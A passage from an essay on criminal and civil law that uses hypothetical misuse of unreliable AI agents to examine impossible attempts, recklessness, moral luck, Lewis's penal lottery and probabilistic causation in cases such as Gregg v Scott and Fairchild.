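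A year earlier, in *Anderton v Ryan*, the Lords had acquitted a woman who bought a video recorder that she wrongly believed was stolen, reasoning that buying a recorder that isn't stolen is "objectively innocent". Lord Bridge, who had been in the majority, now said that the decision was wrong, because every failed attempt is innocent if we ignore what the person was trying to do. A man who stabs his own bolster has normally done nothing wrong, but he has attempted murder if he thinks it is his sleeping enemy.

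If a person can be guilty of an attempt that had no chance of succeeding, a one-in-six chance can hardly be too low. It makes no difference to guilt whether the agent failed because of an unlucky draw or because the intended victim had changed his email address and the agent could never have reached him. But a person can't be guilty of attempting an imaginary crime. Someone who sends an agent to criticise a neighbour's poetry, wrongly believing this is illegal, has attempted no offence.

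Duff thinks the law goes too far here. He would acquit some people whose efforts are so misconceived that they never come close to committing the crime, such as a man who tries to refine cocaine from a powder that contains none. But he would not acquit the woman in case A, whose method sometimes works.

### Methods that hardly ever work

The *Model Penal Code* makes an exception for hopeless methods. Section 5.05(2) covers attempts so "inherently unlikely" to lead to a crime that neither the conduct nor the person is dangerous enough to the public to justify the usual grading. The court must then convict the person of a less serious offence or, in extreme cases, may dismiss the prosecution.

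Voodoo is the standard example. In *Once More unto the Breach*, Hasnas (2002) imagines a refugee from Haiti who recognises a former member of the dictator's secret police, makes a doll of him and drives a needle through its heart. The refugee wants the man dead and does everything he thinks will kill him, so he seems to satisfy every element of attempted murder. Yet few people would want him imprisoned for it.

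Some American lawmakers have gone beyond reducing the sentence. Arkansas allows a defence when the conduct is inherently unlikely to end in a crime and neither the conduct nor the defendant is dangerous enough to warrant criminal liability, according to the statute text in PocketLaw's *Mitigation — Affirmative defense*. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft of Report No. 7* proposed that when an attempt comes close to success only in the defendant's imagination, the conduct must also be "reasonably adapted" to committing the offence. Under a similar test in the textbook section *§ 27.07 Defense*, the defence applies if a reasonable person would regard the method as "completely inappropriate" to the aim.

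An AI system with a one-in-six chance of causing the harm is not nearly unreliable enough to qualify. Those are the odds of Russian roulette, and nobody thinks it harmless to subject an enemy to that. There are three reasons to be cautious about accepting even a one-in-a-thousand chance as low enough.

A method can be suited to causing harm even if it is unlikely to succeed. A rifle shot from a mile away may have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting, but a rifle is still a suitable weapon. The same is true of an unreliable AI agent that can send messages, order goods and control devices. Telling a chatbot to stop a man's heart, when it can only produce text in a private window, is much more like sticking pins in a voodoo doll.

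A person can also easily rerun an agent. If each run has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring the man, a thousand runs have about a 63% chance of injuring him at least once (1 − 0.999^1000). Someone who writes a short script to restart the agent whenever it fails can therefore have a much higher chance of injuring him than a single run would give. But if the agent fails because it lacks a necessary ability, more runs won't raise that chance. A court should therefore consider what the whole plan was likely to achieve, not just the run that the police discovered.

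Finally, section 5.05(2) requires the person to be harmless as well as the conduct. The man with the doll may pose no danger as long as he relies on dolls. A woman who has seen a chatbot fail may try something better next time, and the same product may be able to do far more after its next update. Christie, in *The Relevance of Harm*, would punish impossible attempts only when the conduct could cause imminent harm, rather than speculative future harm. This limit would help the user of the text-only chatbot if our only worry is what she might do in the future, but it would not help the woman in case A.

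### Risking harm without aiming at it

The landlord in case B was also lucky, and the old man on the top floor got through the winter unhurt. Is the landlord guilty of attempting to injure him?

In England he generally isn't guilty of an attempt, even if he foresaw a 60% chance of serious injury, because an attempt requires intention. If the injury had happened, his recklessness would have been enough for some offences of causing injury. The outcome therefore matters much more to him than to the woman in case A. Without the injury, he may be guilty of no crime instead of a serious one, while she is still guilty of attempting a serious crime.

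Dwight Smallwood knew that he had HIV when he raped three women at gunpoint without using a condom. Prosecutors likened the virus to a deadly weapon and charged him with attempted murder. Smallwood argued that the evidence showed at most that he had recklessly endangered the women. In *Dwight Ralph Smallwood v. State of Maryland* (1996), the state's highest court held that the evidence did not support an inference that he intended to kill. It reversed his convictions for attempted murder but let those for rape and robbery stand. *Bone of Contention*, an article in the magazine POZ, reports that the prosecutor had offered no evidence of any aim beyond rape and robbery, and that the chance of transmission in a single act was below 1%, far lower than the chance of killing someone by firing a loaded gun at their head.

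The low risk mattered because nothing else showed what Smallwood wanted. If he had told a friend that he hoped to infect the women and kill them, a 1% chance would not have prevented his conviction. The woman in case A could benefit from the same lack of evidence, but only if nobody finds her instructions to the agent.

In English law, an attempt can be harder to prove when the defendant was unsure of a fact than when he was unsure of the result. In *Pace and Rogers* (2014), scrap dealers bought metal that they may have suspected was stolen, but it came from undercover police. Suspicion would have been enough for the completed offence. The Court of Appeal held that it was not enough for an attempt, which requires intention as to every element of the offence. The study site PastPaperHero contrasts this with *Khan* (1990), an attempted rape case in which the court accepted recklessness about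 a circumstance. So a person who tries to injure someone may be guilty of an attempt even if success is very unlikely, while a person who thinks goods are quite likely to be stolen, but would be just as happy if they weren't, may not be guilty of attempting to handle stolen goods.

### Attacking and endangering

Duff defends the rule that an attempt requires intention. He thinks that a person who intends harm directs their action at it, so a failed attack is still an attack. A person who only takes a risk has not directed their action at anyone, and their conduct is "potentially, rather than essentially, injurious". They are responsible for causing the harm if it happens, but if it doesn't, very little connects them to the harm they risked.

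Duff compares two ways a person can be connected to a harm, by aiming at it or by causing it. The woman whose agent fails still aimed at the injury, while a landlord who injures his tenant caused the injury without aiming at it. Either connection can be enough for a serious conviction, but a landlord whose tenant is unhurt has neither.

His opponents object that this leaves too much to luck. The criminal law scholar Andrew Ashworth asks why recklessness should be enough for a completed offence but not for an attempt at it. Two people may throw rubbish off a roof, both knowing that someone may be below, and only one of them hits anybody. If they are equally to blame, it seems unfair that one is guilty of wounding and the other of nothing. Scottish law partly accepts this argument. In *Cawthorne* (1968), a man who fired shots into a room with people in it was guilty of attempted murder even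 if he had only been wickedly reckless about killing them. Ashworth would not make every reckless near miss an attempt, because that could extend the criminal law too far.

Duff's view is hardest to accept when the harm is virtually certain. Suppose a man puts a bomb on a passenger plane to claim the insurance on his cargo. He would be delighted if the passengers survived. The bomb fails to go off. Duff would require a direct intention to kill, so on his view the bomber was willing to become a murderer but did not attempt murder. Most people would surely call it attempted murder. Section 5.01 of the Code rightly covers this case, because it applies to a person who acts believing that they will cause the result. English courts have reached a similar position in attempted murder trials by letting juries find an intention to kill from the fact that the defendant foresaw death as virtually certain.

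The Code's rule makes sense for a bomb on a plane but creates a difficulty in case C, where the risk is spread thinly over many people. The company believes that ten million uses of its system will injure about ten people. If nobody is hurt, the rule could be read literally to mean that the company attempted to injure ten users. That would be absurd, for the same reasons that it would be wrong to treat a careful hospital or railway as injuring people knowingly.

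Duff's division also leaves out people who want the risk itself. Suppose the woman in case A wants to expose the man to a one-in-six chance of injury, and will feel that justice has been done whether or not he is hurt. She seems like an attacker because she has aimed her action at him, but her plan has not failed if he is unhurt. By Duff's test of failure, she therefore intends to endanger him but not to injure him. Morally she is surely much closer to the ordinary attacker than to the landlord, yet an English prosecutor might struggle to convict her of an attempt.

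Endangerment offences cover some of these cases. Under section 211.2 of the *Model Penal Code*, it is a misdemeanour to recklessly do something that places or may place another person in danger of death or serious injury. The landlord could be guilty of this even if the lift works perfectly all winter. But a misdemeanour is a minor crime, punishable by at most one year in prison under the Code, and the penalty is the same whether the risk was 2% or 60%.

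England has no general offence of reckless endangerment, but it has specific ones, such as dangerous driving and damaging property while being reckless about endangering life. Businesses also have a duty under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 not to expose the public to risks that they could reasonably have avoided. In a 1993 case, the Science Museum in London had failed to maintain its cooling equipment properly, and bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease could have escaped into the street. The Court of Appeal held that a possibility of danger was enough, so the prosecution did not have to show that anyone had breathed in the bacteria. A landlord who runs his flats as a business could face a similar prosecution over an unsafe AI agent.

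### The problem of moral luck

Suppose Ann and Beth launch identical agents against two men. Ann's agent injures her victim and Beth's doesn't. Both women are guilty of serious crimes, but does Ann deserve more punishment?

Thomas Nagel's essay *Moral Luck* (1976) explains why it is difficult to decide whether outcomes should affect blame. Most of us believe people are to blame only for what they can control. Yet we blame a murderer more than a would-be murderer whose bullet hit a passing bird, although neither controlled the bird. Ignoring results would not remove luck from our judgments, because luck also affects the temptations people face and the characters they grow up with. If we ignored everything outside a person's control, there might be nothing left to judge. Nagel doesn't think this paradox has a neat solution.

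In *Crime and Culpability* (2009), Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan argue that people deserve blame for choosing to impose risks on others without good enough reasons. How much blame they deserve depends on the risk they believed they were taking and their reasons for taking it, not on whether harm follows. Ann and Beth made the same choice for the same reasons at the same odds, so they deserve the same punishment. On this view, the law should drop the distinction between attempted and completed crimes.

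Alexander and Ferzan can answer Nagel's worry by distinguishing luck before a choice from luck after it. Perhaps Beth would never have become violent if her childhood had been happier, but she still chose to launch the agent. The random draws came later, and we learn nothing about her choice from them. The legal scholar Sanford Kadish makes the same distinction and compares reducing the punishment for failed attempts to halving the punishment for crimes committed under a half-moon.

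The odds can still matter on this view. Someone who launches an agent she expects to succeed five times in six imposes a greater risk than Ann or Beth, so she may deserve more blame, whether or not she succeeds. The unreliability of a weapon can therefore be a reason for leniency even if the luck of missing is not. It would be a modest reason in case A, because the woman's purpose is bad whatever the odds are.

 

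Duff gives a reason to think that results matter. He imagines that he has shot at his enemy and is horrified by what he has done. Then he discovers that the bullet missed and the man had only fainted. "Thank God", he says, "I didn't kill him." He is relieved for the man's sake, but also for his own, because he has not become a murderer. Duff thinks that courts should use punishment to tell offenders how serious their wrong was, and that giving Ann and Beth the same sentence would imply that it did not matter whether anyone got hurt.

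The relief makes sense, but it doesn't show that a person who misses is less to blame. A careful driver feels the same relief when a child who ran in front of her car gets up unhurt, and she would not have been to blame even if the child had been hurt. The court can also give Ann and Beth the same sentence and still recognize the different outcomes, by convicting Ann of causing an injury and Beth of attempting to cause one, and by ordering Ann to pay compensation.

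### Katz's three poisoners

Katz (2000), in *Why the Successful Assassin Is More Wicked than the Unsuccessful One*, tries to defend the difference without relying on intuitions about luck. He compares three men who each poison five people, intending to kill them:

- **Michael** lets the poison work, and all five die.
- **Larry** has regrets. He saves all five by killing a bystander and transplanting the bystander's organs into them.
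- **Stephen** has used too weak a dose, and all five survive.

Katz argues that Stephen is less wicked than Larry, because both men's intended victims survive but Larry kills someone else. He also argues that Larry is no worse than Michael, since Larry kills one person and Michael kills five. It follows that Stephen is less wicked than Michael, although the two differ only in luck.

Someone who thinks results don't matter will reject the comparison between Larry and Michael. If an attempted murder is as bad as a murder, Larry has committed six such wrongs and Michael five. Katz, who credits this objection to Alexander, replies by introducing Larry Junior, who plans from the start to poison five people and then save them by killing a sixth. Larry Junior intends only one death, so he is less wicked than Michael even if results don't matter. The original Larry does the same things, but decides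 on the rescue a few seconds after giving the poison instead of a few seconds before. Katz doubts that those seconds could make him much worse.

When they gave the poison, Larry expected five people to die, whereas Larry Junior expected them to live. Similarly, a man who switches to blanks just before he pulls the trigger is very different from one who wishes just afterwards that he had, even though only seconds separate them. Anyone who thinks that blame depends on what people choose to risk will put great weight on what Larry believed when he gave the poison. Katz's argument is ingenious, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already think that results matter.

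The argument for equal blame is unusually clear in Ann and Beth's case because they did the same things. They differ only in random draws the software made after both had finished. By contrast, a gunman who hits may have aimed more carefully than one who misses, so his success is some evidence of greater determination.

### Lewis's penal lottery

Even if Ann and Beth deserve the same punishment, the law might already be giving it to them in the form of an equal risk. In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), David Lewis imagines a court that makes attempted murderers draw straws. Those who draw a short straw die, and the rest go free. The mix of straws matches the risk that the criminal imposed, so someone who gave his victim an 80% chance of dying draws from eight short straws and two long ones. Everyone who imposed the same risk gets the same punishment, an equal risk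 of death.

Lewis then changes the lottery step by step until it becomes the system we have. An official could draw the straws before the trial, first in secret and then in public. The winners could get a short prison sentence instead of going free, so that people take the trial seriously. The official could replace the straws with a re-enactment of the crime, using a volunteer as the victim, and the criminal would lose if the volunteer died. Finally, to spare the volunteers, the court could use the original crime as the re-enactment. The criminal would lose the lottery if the victim died and win if the victim survived. Courts do this now when they punish murder more severely than attempted murder.

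The lottery also works with prison terms. Suppose that an attacker gets fifteen years if the victim is injured and three if not. These sentences are invented, but they show how the expected punishment rises with the risk:

| Risk to the victim | Equivalent straws | Average sentence |
|---|---|---|
| One in six, as in case A | 1 short, 5 long | 5 years |
| 40% | 4 short, 6 long | 7.8 years |
| 80% | 8 short, 2 long | 12.6 years |

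If 600 women each ran the agent once, about 100 would get fifteen years and the rest would get three. Before their agents finished running, Ann and Beth each had an expected sentence of five years. A person with a more reliable agent would have had a longer expected sentence, without any judge having to work out the odds.

Lewis stages an argument between "Yes" and "No" over whether such a lottery is fair. Yes points out that everyone faces the same odds, and that we accept lotteries elsewhere, such as when we have to assign a burden that we can't divide. No replies that one prisoner dies while an equally guilty one walks free, and that we are the ones who left their fates to chance. Lewis thinks that Yes is winning the argument but that justice is somehow on No's side. *Attempts and Lotteries* (2020), a set of teaching notes from Pomona College, identifies one way to resist him, which is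 to treat the suffering itself as the punishment, not the risk of it. On that view, Ann and Beth would get very different punishments.

Another reason to side with No applies when the penalty is prison. A lottery is a reasonable way to allocate a burden that can't be divided, such as a death sentence. But years in prison are easy to divide, so a court that thinks Ann and Beth each deserve five years can give each of them five years.

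Lewis could reply that the court would first have to know the risk, which he thought nearly impossible to measure. He was probably right about a gunman, but investigators could run copies of the woman's agent several hundred times against a simulated victim and count the injuries. The estimate would be imperfect, since the agent might behave differently in a simulation and its maker might have withdrawn that version. It would still be much better than any estimate of a gunman's aim, so courts would have less excuse for letting the sentence depend on chance.

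Lewis also considers the argument that lighter sentences for failure discourage people from trying again. If Beth faces the full penalty after one failed run, she may feel she has nothing to lose by starting another. His answer is to punish two attempts more severely than one, whether or not either succeeds. This would work well for attempts made through AI agents, because they usually keep logs that a court could use to count the runs.

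Outcome luck matters less for the company in case C, because the company is almost certain to injure somebody. A much smaller company with the same software and equally careless managers will probably injure nobody, and its managers may never have to explain themselves to a court.

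## Causation when an act only raises the chance of harm

To convict the woman in case A of injuring the man, rather than only attempting to, a prosecutor has to prove that she caused his injury. Her lawyer might argue that she only made the injury possible and that chance determined whether it happened.

The usual legal test, adopted in section 2.03 of the *Model Penal Code*, is but-for causation, under which an act caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. The test is easy to apply in case A: if the woman hadn't launched the agent, the man would have spent the evening unhurt at home. It doesn't matter that the agent usually fails, because the comparison is between what happened and what would have happened without the launch. Someone who wins a lottery at ten million to one would still not have won without buying a ticket. Courts also refuse to hold people liable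 for results that are too remote from what they did, but it is hard to call a result remote when the defendant was trying to bring it about.

Suppose a factory starts releasing a chemical, and the proportion of its neighbours who develop a lung disease each year rises from 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. One neighbour develops the disease. The chemical may have caused her illness, or she might have fallen ill anyway. Here, as in case A, somebody "only raised the chance" of harm, but the man's injury in case A had no other possible cause.

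The same accident may or may not be traceable to the defendant's fault, depending on what the fault was. Suppose a landlord's AI agent drops a lift and injures an elderly tenant. If the landlord should have kept his caretaker, who would have run the lift safely, then his decision to use an agent caused the injury. But perhaps any sensible landlord would have used an agent, and his only fault was choosing one with a 3% chance of injuring the tenant when he could have had one with a 2% chance. Then the tenant might have been hurt anyway, even if the logs show which command dropped the lift. Engineers could test the safer agent hundreds of times to learn how often it fails, but they couldn't learn whether it would have failed that day.

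### Causes as probability-raisers

Many philosophers have tried to define causation in terms of probability. The central idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*, is that causes change the probabilities of their effects. Hitchcock (1993) gives the example of smoking, which causes lung cancer. Smokers are more likely to get the disease, though many never do and some non-smokers do.

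Patrick Suppes developed a probabilistic theory of causation in 1970. In his theory, an earlier event C is a candidate cause of E if E is more likely given C. This condition alone is too broad, because a storm is more likely when a barometer falls, but the falling barometer doesn't cause the storm. Suppes therefore excluded candidates that make no difference to the probability of E once we take some earlier event into account. If we already know that the air pressure has dropped, the barometer reading doesn't change the probability of a storm.

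David Lewis, who devised the penal lottery, analyzed causation using counterfactuals instead. On his view, event E depends on event C if the chance of E would have been much lower without C, and C causes E if a chain of such dependences connects them. The woman's launch raises the man's chance of injury from almost nothing to one in six, so it clearly counts as a cause if he is injured.

An act can raise the chance of a harm that it did not cause. Suppose Ann and Beth each launch an agent to injure the same man, and each agent has a one-in-six chance of succeeding. Ann's agent brings a garage door down on him, while Beth's sends a few emails and stops. Beth raised his chance of injury from about 17% to about 31% (1 − (5/6)²), but her agent had nothing to do with the door. Someone who defines causing a harm as raising its chance could reply that the effect to explain is an injury by Ann's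 agent, which Beth did not make more likely, but we can describe the effect that way only if we already know who caused the injury.

An act can also cause a harm that it made less likely. In an example that Suppes credited to Deborah Rosen, a golfer hits a bad shot, and the ball strikes a tree and bounces into the hole. Similarly, suppose the woman's brother is about to attack the man, with a 90% chance of injuring him. She persuades her brother to stay at home and let her use her agent instead, and the agent injures the man. Her plan made the man much safer, but she clearly caused his injury.

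Hitchcock points out that the most troubling counterexamples threaten only theories of actual causation, which concern whether one particular event caused another. They do not undermine the claim that some kinds of event tend to cause others. This distinction is useful in law because an act's tendency to cause harm determines how dangerous it was, but a claim for compensation usually requires proof that the act caused the claimant's harm.

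### Wright's test

The but-for test is known to fail when either of two acts would have caused the harm alone. If two arsonists independently light fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire would have been enough, the test counts neither arsonist as a cause, because the house would have burned down without his fire.

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a better test in 1985, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. The first fire, the dry timber and the absence of a fire engine were together enough to destroy the house. Without the first fire, the rest of that set is not enough. The first arsonist therefore caused the damage, and by the same reasoning so did the second.

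Wright's test is hard to apply when harm depends on chance, because it requires a set of conditions sufficient for the injury. The woman's launch, her agent's abilities and the man's presence in his garage are not sufficient, since the same conditions leave him unhurt five times out of six. Read literally, the test implies that she did not cause his injury even when the agent succeeds.

For an ordinary computer, we can repair this by adding the starting number of its random-number formula and the state of the servers to the set, because together these determine the output. If the software took its random numbers from radioactive decay, and physicists are right that decay is truly random, there might be nothing to add. We could then require only that the set made the injury likely enough, but this would bring back the problems of probability-raising.

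The factory's neighbour knows what it would mean for the chemical to have caused her illness but can't find out whether it did, so even a perfect definition of causation wouldn't help her.

### The share of victims who owe their harm to an act

Of every 1,000 people near the factory, three fall ill in a year. Two of them would have fallen ill anyway, so the chemical caused one in three of the illnesses. If *r*₀ is the risk without the exposure and *r*₁ is the risk with it, the share of illnesses caused by the exposure is (*r*₁ − *r*₀)/*r*₁. Civil courts normally require a claimant to prove causation on the balance of probabilities, meaning that the exposure more likely than not caused the harm. The neighbour loses because the chance that the chemical caused the illness is only one in three.

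The share of cases attributable to an exposure exceeds a half only if the exposure more than doubles the risk. Lord Phillips calls this the "doubles the risk" test in the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011). He discusses a case in which women suffered blood clots after moving to a newer type of contraceptive pill. The parties assumed that the women, if warned, would have stayed on the older pill, which also carried some risk. The women therefore had to show that the newer pill was at least twice as dangerous. The judge found that it was about 1.7 times as dangerous, which implies a share of about 41%, and their claims failed.

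The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The exposed and unexposed groups are otherwise alike. If people near the factory also smoke more, tobacco may explain some of the extra illness.
- The exposure never prevents the harm. If the chemical protected one person in every thousand and made two others ill, the total would still rise from two to three, but two of the three victims would owe their illness to it.
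- The exposure does not bring forward or worsen harm that would have happened anyway. A woman who falls ill in March instead of December counts among the two unavoidable cases, although the chemical cost her nine months of health.
- The claimant is typical of her group. Evidence about her in particular, such as a genetic test, could change the figure.

If the groups are alike but the second or third assumption fails, the true share is higher. A figure like one third is therefore best read as a minimum, as the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins pointed out in the 1980s. A court that treats it as the probability of causation may be too hard on claimants.

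Even when all the assumptions hold, the balance of probabilities gives odd totals. Suppose that a million people are exposed, the risk without the exposure is 2 in 1,000, and everyone who falls ill sues:

| Risk with exposure | Victims | Victims who owe their illness to it | Victims paid in full under the usual rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 (33%) | 0 |
| 4 in 1,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 (50%) | 0 |
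| 5 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 (60%) | 5,000 |

A negligent factory that makes two thousand people ill pays nothing, but one that makes three thousand ill pays for them and for two thousand others whose illness it didn't cause. The company that declined the £50,000 fix in case C would also pay for too many injuries. The fix would have protected nine of its ten injured users, so each of the ten could show that its absence probably caused her injury. If the fix would have prevented only four of the ten injuries, none of the users could show this.

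### Suing for a lost chance

One way around the problem is to treat the claimant's lost chance of staying healthy as a loss separate from her illness. She can prove that loss even if she can't prove that she would have stayed well.

Malcolm Gregg made this argument to the House of Lords in *Gregg v. Scott* (2005). His doctor had negligently told him that a lump under his arm was harmless. It was cancer, and the mistake delayed his treatment by nine months. According to the expert evidence, 42% of such patients survive for ten years if treated promptly, and the delay had reduced Gregg's chance to 25%. The trial judge dismissed his claim because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment, and the Lords upheld the decision by three to two. Of every 100 patients treated late, 75 die within ten years, and 58 of those would have died even if treated promptly. By the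 share-of-harm calculation, the delay therefore causes 17 of the 75 deaths, or about 23%.

Lord Nicholls, dissenting, thought it "irrational and indefensible" to compensate a patient who loses a 55% chance of recovery but not one who loses a 45% chance. He thought this would make a doctor's duty to a patient with poor prospects "hollow". Judges already award damages for some lost chances. In 1911 a woman won compensation because the organisers of a beauty competition had deprived her of the chance to be among the winners. Courts also compensate clients who lose the chance to sue because their solicitors miss a deadline.

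Lord Hoffmann, in the majority, replied that the law treats everything as having a determinate cause, even when nobody knows what it is. He relied on *Hotson* (1987), in which a boy fell out of a tree and a hospital failed to diagnose his injured hip for five days. There was a 25% chance that prompt treatment would have saved the joint. The Lords refused to compensate him for losing that chance, because either enough blood vessels had survived the fall or they hadn't, and probably they hadn't. Lord Hoffmann thought the progress of Gregg's cancer was equally determinate. "What we lack is knowledge", he said, and the law deals with that through the burden of proof. He recognised human choices as an exception, which may partly explain the cases about contests and negotiations. (Whether an AI agent's choices deserve the same treatment is a separate matter.)

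This argument would probably cover most stochastic systems too. A computer's random draw comes from a formula, so a tenant whose landlord chose the 3% agent could not easily claim to have lost a chance in any deeper sense than Gregg did. But determinism doesn't show that the result in *Gregg* was fair. If biology had settled Gregg's fate in advance, it had also settled the fate of a patient with a 55% chance, who receives full damages.

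Lord Hoffmann's practical argument seems stronger. He argued that compensating everyone whom a doctor may have harmed would have huge consequences for insurers and the National Health Service, and that Parliament should decide whether to do it. Hogg's *Re-establishing Orthodoxy in the Realm of Causation* also defends the result.

### Making the defendant pay for increasing a risk

British courts have been more generous to workers. In *McGhee* (1973), a Scottish case, a brick kiln worker developed dermatitis after having to cycle home covered in dust because his employer provided no showers. The employer was at fault for not providing showers, but not for the dust itself. No expert could say whether a shower would have prevented the dermatitis. The House of Lords held the employer liable anyway, and later judges have taken the case to mean that materially increasing the risk was enough.

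Lord Salmon defended the decision with invented figures, but he made a mistake in reasoning from them. If workers had a 52% risk of dermatitis with showers and a 90% risk without them, the usual rule would not make the employer liable, because a worker would probably have fallen ill anyway. But if the risk with showers were 48%, Lord Salmon thought, an employer who raised it to only 60% would be liable. He found this contrast absurd. In the second example, however, the claimant is one of the 60 workers in every hundred who fall ill without showers, and 48 of those 60, or 80%, would have fallen ill with showers too. Under the "doubles the risk" test, the employer is not liable in either example.

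In *Wilsher* (1988), the House of Lords considered how far *McGhee* extended. A hospital had negligently given a premature baby too much oxygen and he went blind, but four other conditions could also have blinded him. The Lords refused to hold the hospital liable merely for adding to the risk, because its failure to guard against one of five possible causes was no evidence that this cause had blinded him.

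*Fairchild* (2002) concerned mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by asbestos. Several employers had negligently exposed each victim to asbestos dust. On the medical evidence, a single fibre might have started the disease, and nobody could tell which employer's fibre it was. Under the usual rule, each employer could avoid liability by arguing that another might have caused the disease. The House of Lords held each employer liable for having materially increased the risk. Lord Bingham accepted that this might be unjust to an employer who had not caused the illness, but thought it worse to leave the victims without compensation.

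In *Barker* (2006), the House of Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. This benefited insurers because many employers had gone out of business and nobody would pay their shares. Within months, Parliament reversed that part of the decision for mesothelioma, so a victim can now recover full damages from any one negligent employer, which may then seek contributions from the others.

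Lord Phillips noticed a puzzle in *Barker*. If a court can work out that an employer contributed 10% of the risk, it has also shown that this employer probably did not cause the disease, which would defeat the claim under the ordinary rule. The best explanation for holding the employer liable anyway is probably that the courts had made a policy choice. Under the ordinary rule, ten employers who each contributed 10% of the risk would all escape liability, although at least one of them had certainly caused the victim's death.

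That answer is less convincing in *Sienkiewicz* itself. Enid Costello worked at a factory in Cheshire from 1966 to 1984 and died of mesothelioma in 2006. Her employer had negligently exposed her to a little asbestos, but everybody breathes in some from the general atmosphere. The trial judge found that her job had raised her risk from 24 to 28.39 in a million, an increase of 18%, and dismissed the claim. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision, and the Supreme Court's seven judges unanimously upheld the reversal, as the UKSC Blog's *Case comment Sienkiewicz administratrix of the estate of Enid Costello deceased* reports. On the standard assumptions, there was only about a 15% chance that the factory exposure caused her death (4.39/28.39), yet the company was liable for full damages.

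Basing an argument about AI on the *Fairchild* exception would be risky. In *Barker*, Lord Hoffmann said that the exception applies only when the competing causes work in the same way, as different sources of asbestos do. He would not have applied it to a smoker with lung cancer who had also worked with asbestos. A claim that a chatbot caused a breakdown, when a bereavement could also explain it, is closer to *Wilsher* than to *Fairchild*.

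### Market shares

California's courts faced a similar problem with diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that doctors gave pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. Decades later, it turned out to cause cancer in some of their daughters. Many companies had made the drug, and the daughters usually couldn't find out which one had supplied their mothers. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California allowed such a claim to go ahead. If a daughter sued companies that had together sold a substantial share of the drug, each would be liable in proportion to its share of the market unless it proved it had not made the pills her mother took.

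Suppose a thousand women each have a claim worth $1 million, and one company sold 20% of the pills. It probably injured about 200 of the women. If every woman could identify who made her pills, the company would owe about $200 million. Under market-share liability, it pays roughly the same total by giving each of the thousand women $200,000, although that is the wrong amount in almost every individual case.

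In this example, DES had certainly caused the illnesses, and the only doubt was who had made the pills. The factory's neighbours have a weaker case, because two thirds of them would have fallen ill without the factory. A court could still order the factory to pay each neighbour a third of her loss. The total would be right, but most of the money would go to people the factory hadn't harmed, and those it had harmed would get too little. Lord Nicholls considered this objection in *Gregg* and called its logic "impeccable", but he thought fairness to patients as a group outweighed it.

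### The stricter rule in criminal law

Criminal courts are much less willing to accept a mere increase in risk as causation. Joshua Banka died in April 2010 after a drug binge that included oxycodone and a gram of heroin he had bought from Marcus Burrage. Under federal law, a dealer faces at least 20 years in prison if death "results from" the use of the drug he sold. Two experts testified that heroin had contributed to Banka's death, but neither could say that he would have lived without it. One said only that his death would have been "very less likely". The trial judge told the jurors that a contributing cause was enough, and they convicted Burrage.

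In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court reversed the conviction on that charge. Justice Scalia wrote that "results from" ordinarily implies but-for causation. In his baseball example, a team's 1–0 win results from its only home run, even though good pitching helped, but nobody would say that a 5–2 win resulted from one early home run. Scalia also thought that the government's looser test would leave courts guessing whether it was enough for a drug to make death 50% more likely, or 15%, or 5%.

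The criminal standard of proof makes the rule even stricter. If a jury had only statistics and needed to be 95% sure of causation, an exposure would have to multiply the risk by twenty, not just double it. Courts don't use a fixed percentage, so the figure is only illustrative. In practice, the decision may have changed less than it seemed to. Weinstein (2019), in *When Cause-in-Fact Is, in Fact, Not the Solution*, argues that it failed to narrow the scope of the 20-year penalty. The decision could help a landlord whose tenant might have been hurt anyway, but it does not help the woman in case A, because without her agent there would have been no injury.

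### Ross on statistical evidence

In *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, the philosopher Lewis Ross argues that civil courts should sometimes hold a defendant liable on statistics alone. Most recent philosophers on the subject disagree. Their favourite example is a pedestrian injured by a negligently driven bus. She doesn't know whose bus it was, but the Blue Bus Company runs 65% of the buses on that route. More likely than not, one of its buses hit her, yet most people are reluctant to hold the company liable.

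Ross points out that refusing to use the statistics also harms someone, because the pedestrian gets nothing. In what he calls epistemic gaps, somebody has wrongfully harmed the claimant and the court knows the group of possible culprits, but no evidence singles one out. He argues that dividing liability by market share then comes closer to correcting the wrong than dismissing the case does. If the loss is £100,000 and the only other company, Red Bus, runs the remaining 35% of buses, dismissal leaves the whole £100,000 uncorrected. If each company pays its share, the pedestrian is compensated and the innocent company loses either £35,000 or £65,000. Ross adds that large companies can usually bear such losses more easily than injured people can, and that employers have more reason to be careful if they know a gap in the evidence won't free them from liability.

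The main objection is that this is unfair to defendants. All the DES manufacturers in Ross's account had been negligent, so none could complain much about paying. But one of the bus companies did nothing wrong, and it has to pay because it runs a lot of buses. In his survey *Recent Work on the Proof Paradox*, Ross describes the related worry that the evidence against the Blue Bus Company would be exactly the same if a red bus had hit the pedestrian. But an eyewitness would probably have said something different in that case.

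Ross has two replies. First, if the companies have similar safety standards, their market shares roughly reflect how much danger each creates, and a company with better standards can prove it and pay less. Second, a company may be responsible for the gap in the evidence, since bus companies could easily fit trackers that would show where each bus was. The same reasoning applies to a business that deletes its AI agent's logs and then argues that nobody can prove what the agent did.

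The second reply is more persuasive, because it gives a reason to hold this defendant responsible for the uncertainty. The first still makes a company pay for accidents it may not have caused, merely because it runs similar risks. Ross's argument also fits the factory poorly. His epistemic gaps require that someone has wrongfully harmed the claimant, and in two out of three cases nobody has harmed the neighbour. *Sienkiewicz*, which he counts in his favour, has the same weakness, since asbestos in the general atmosphere may well have killed Mrs Costello.

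### The same risk in two towns

Suppose two factories release the same chemical, each in a town of 100,000 people. In the northern town, 2 in 1,000 people already developed a lung disease each year, and the chemical raises this to 3. In the southern town, nobody had ever had the disease, and now 1 in 1,000 people develops it each year. The managers of each factory know they will make about a hundred people ill every year, and they carry on because filters are expensive.

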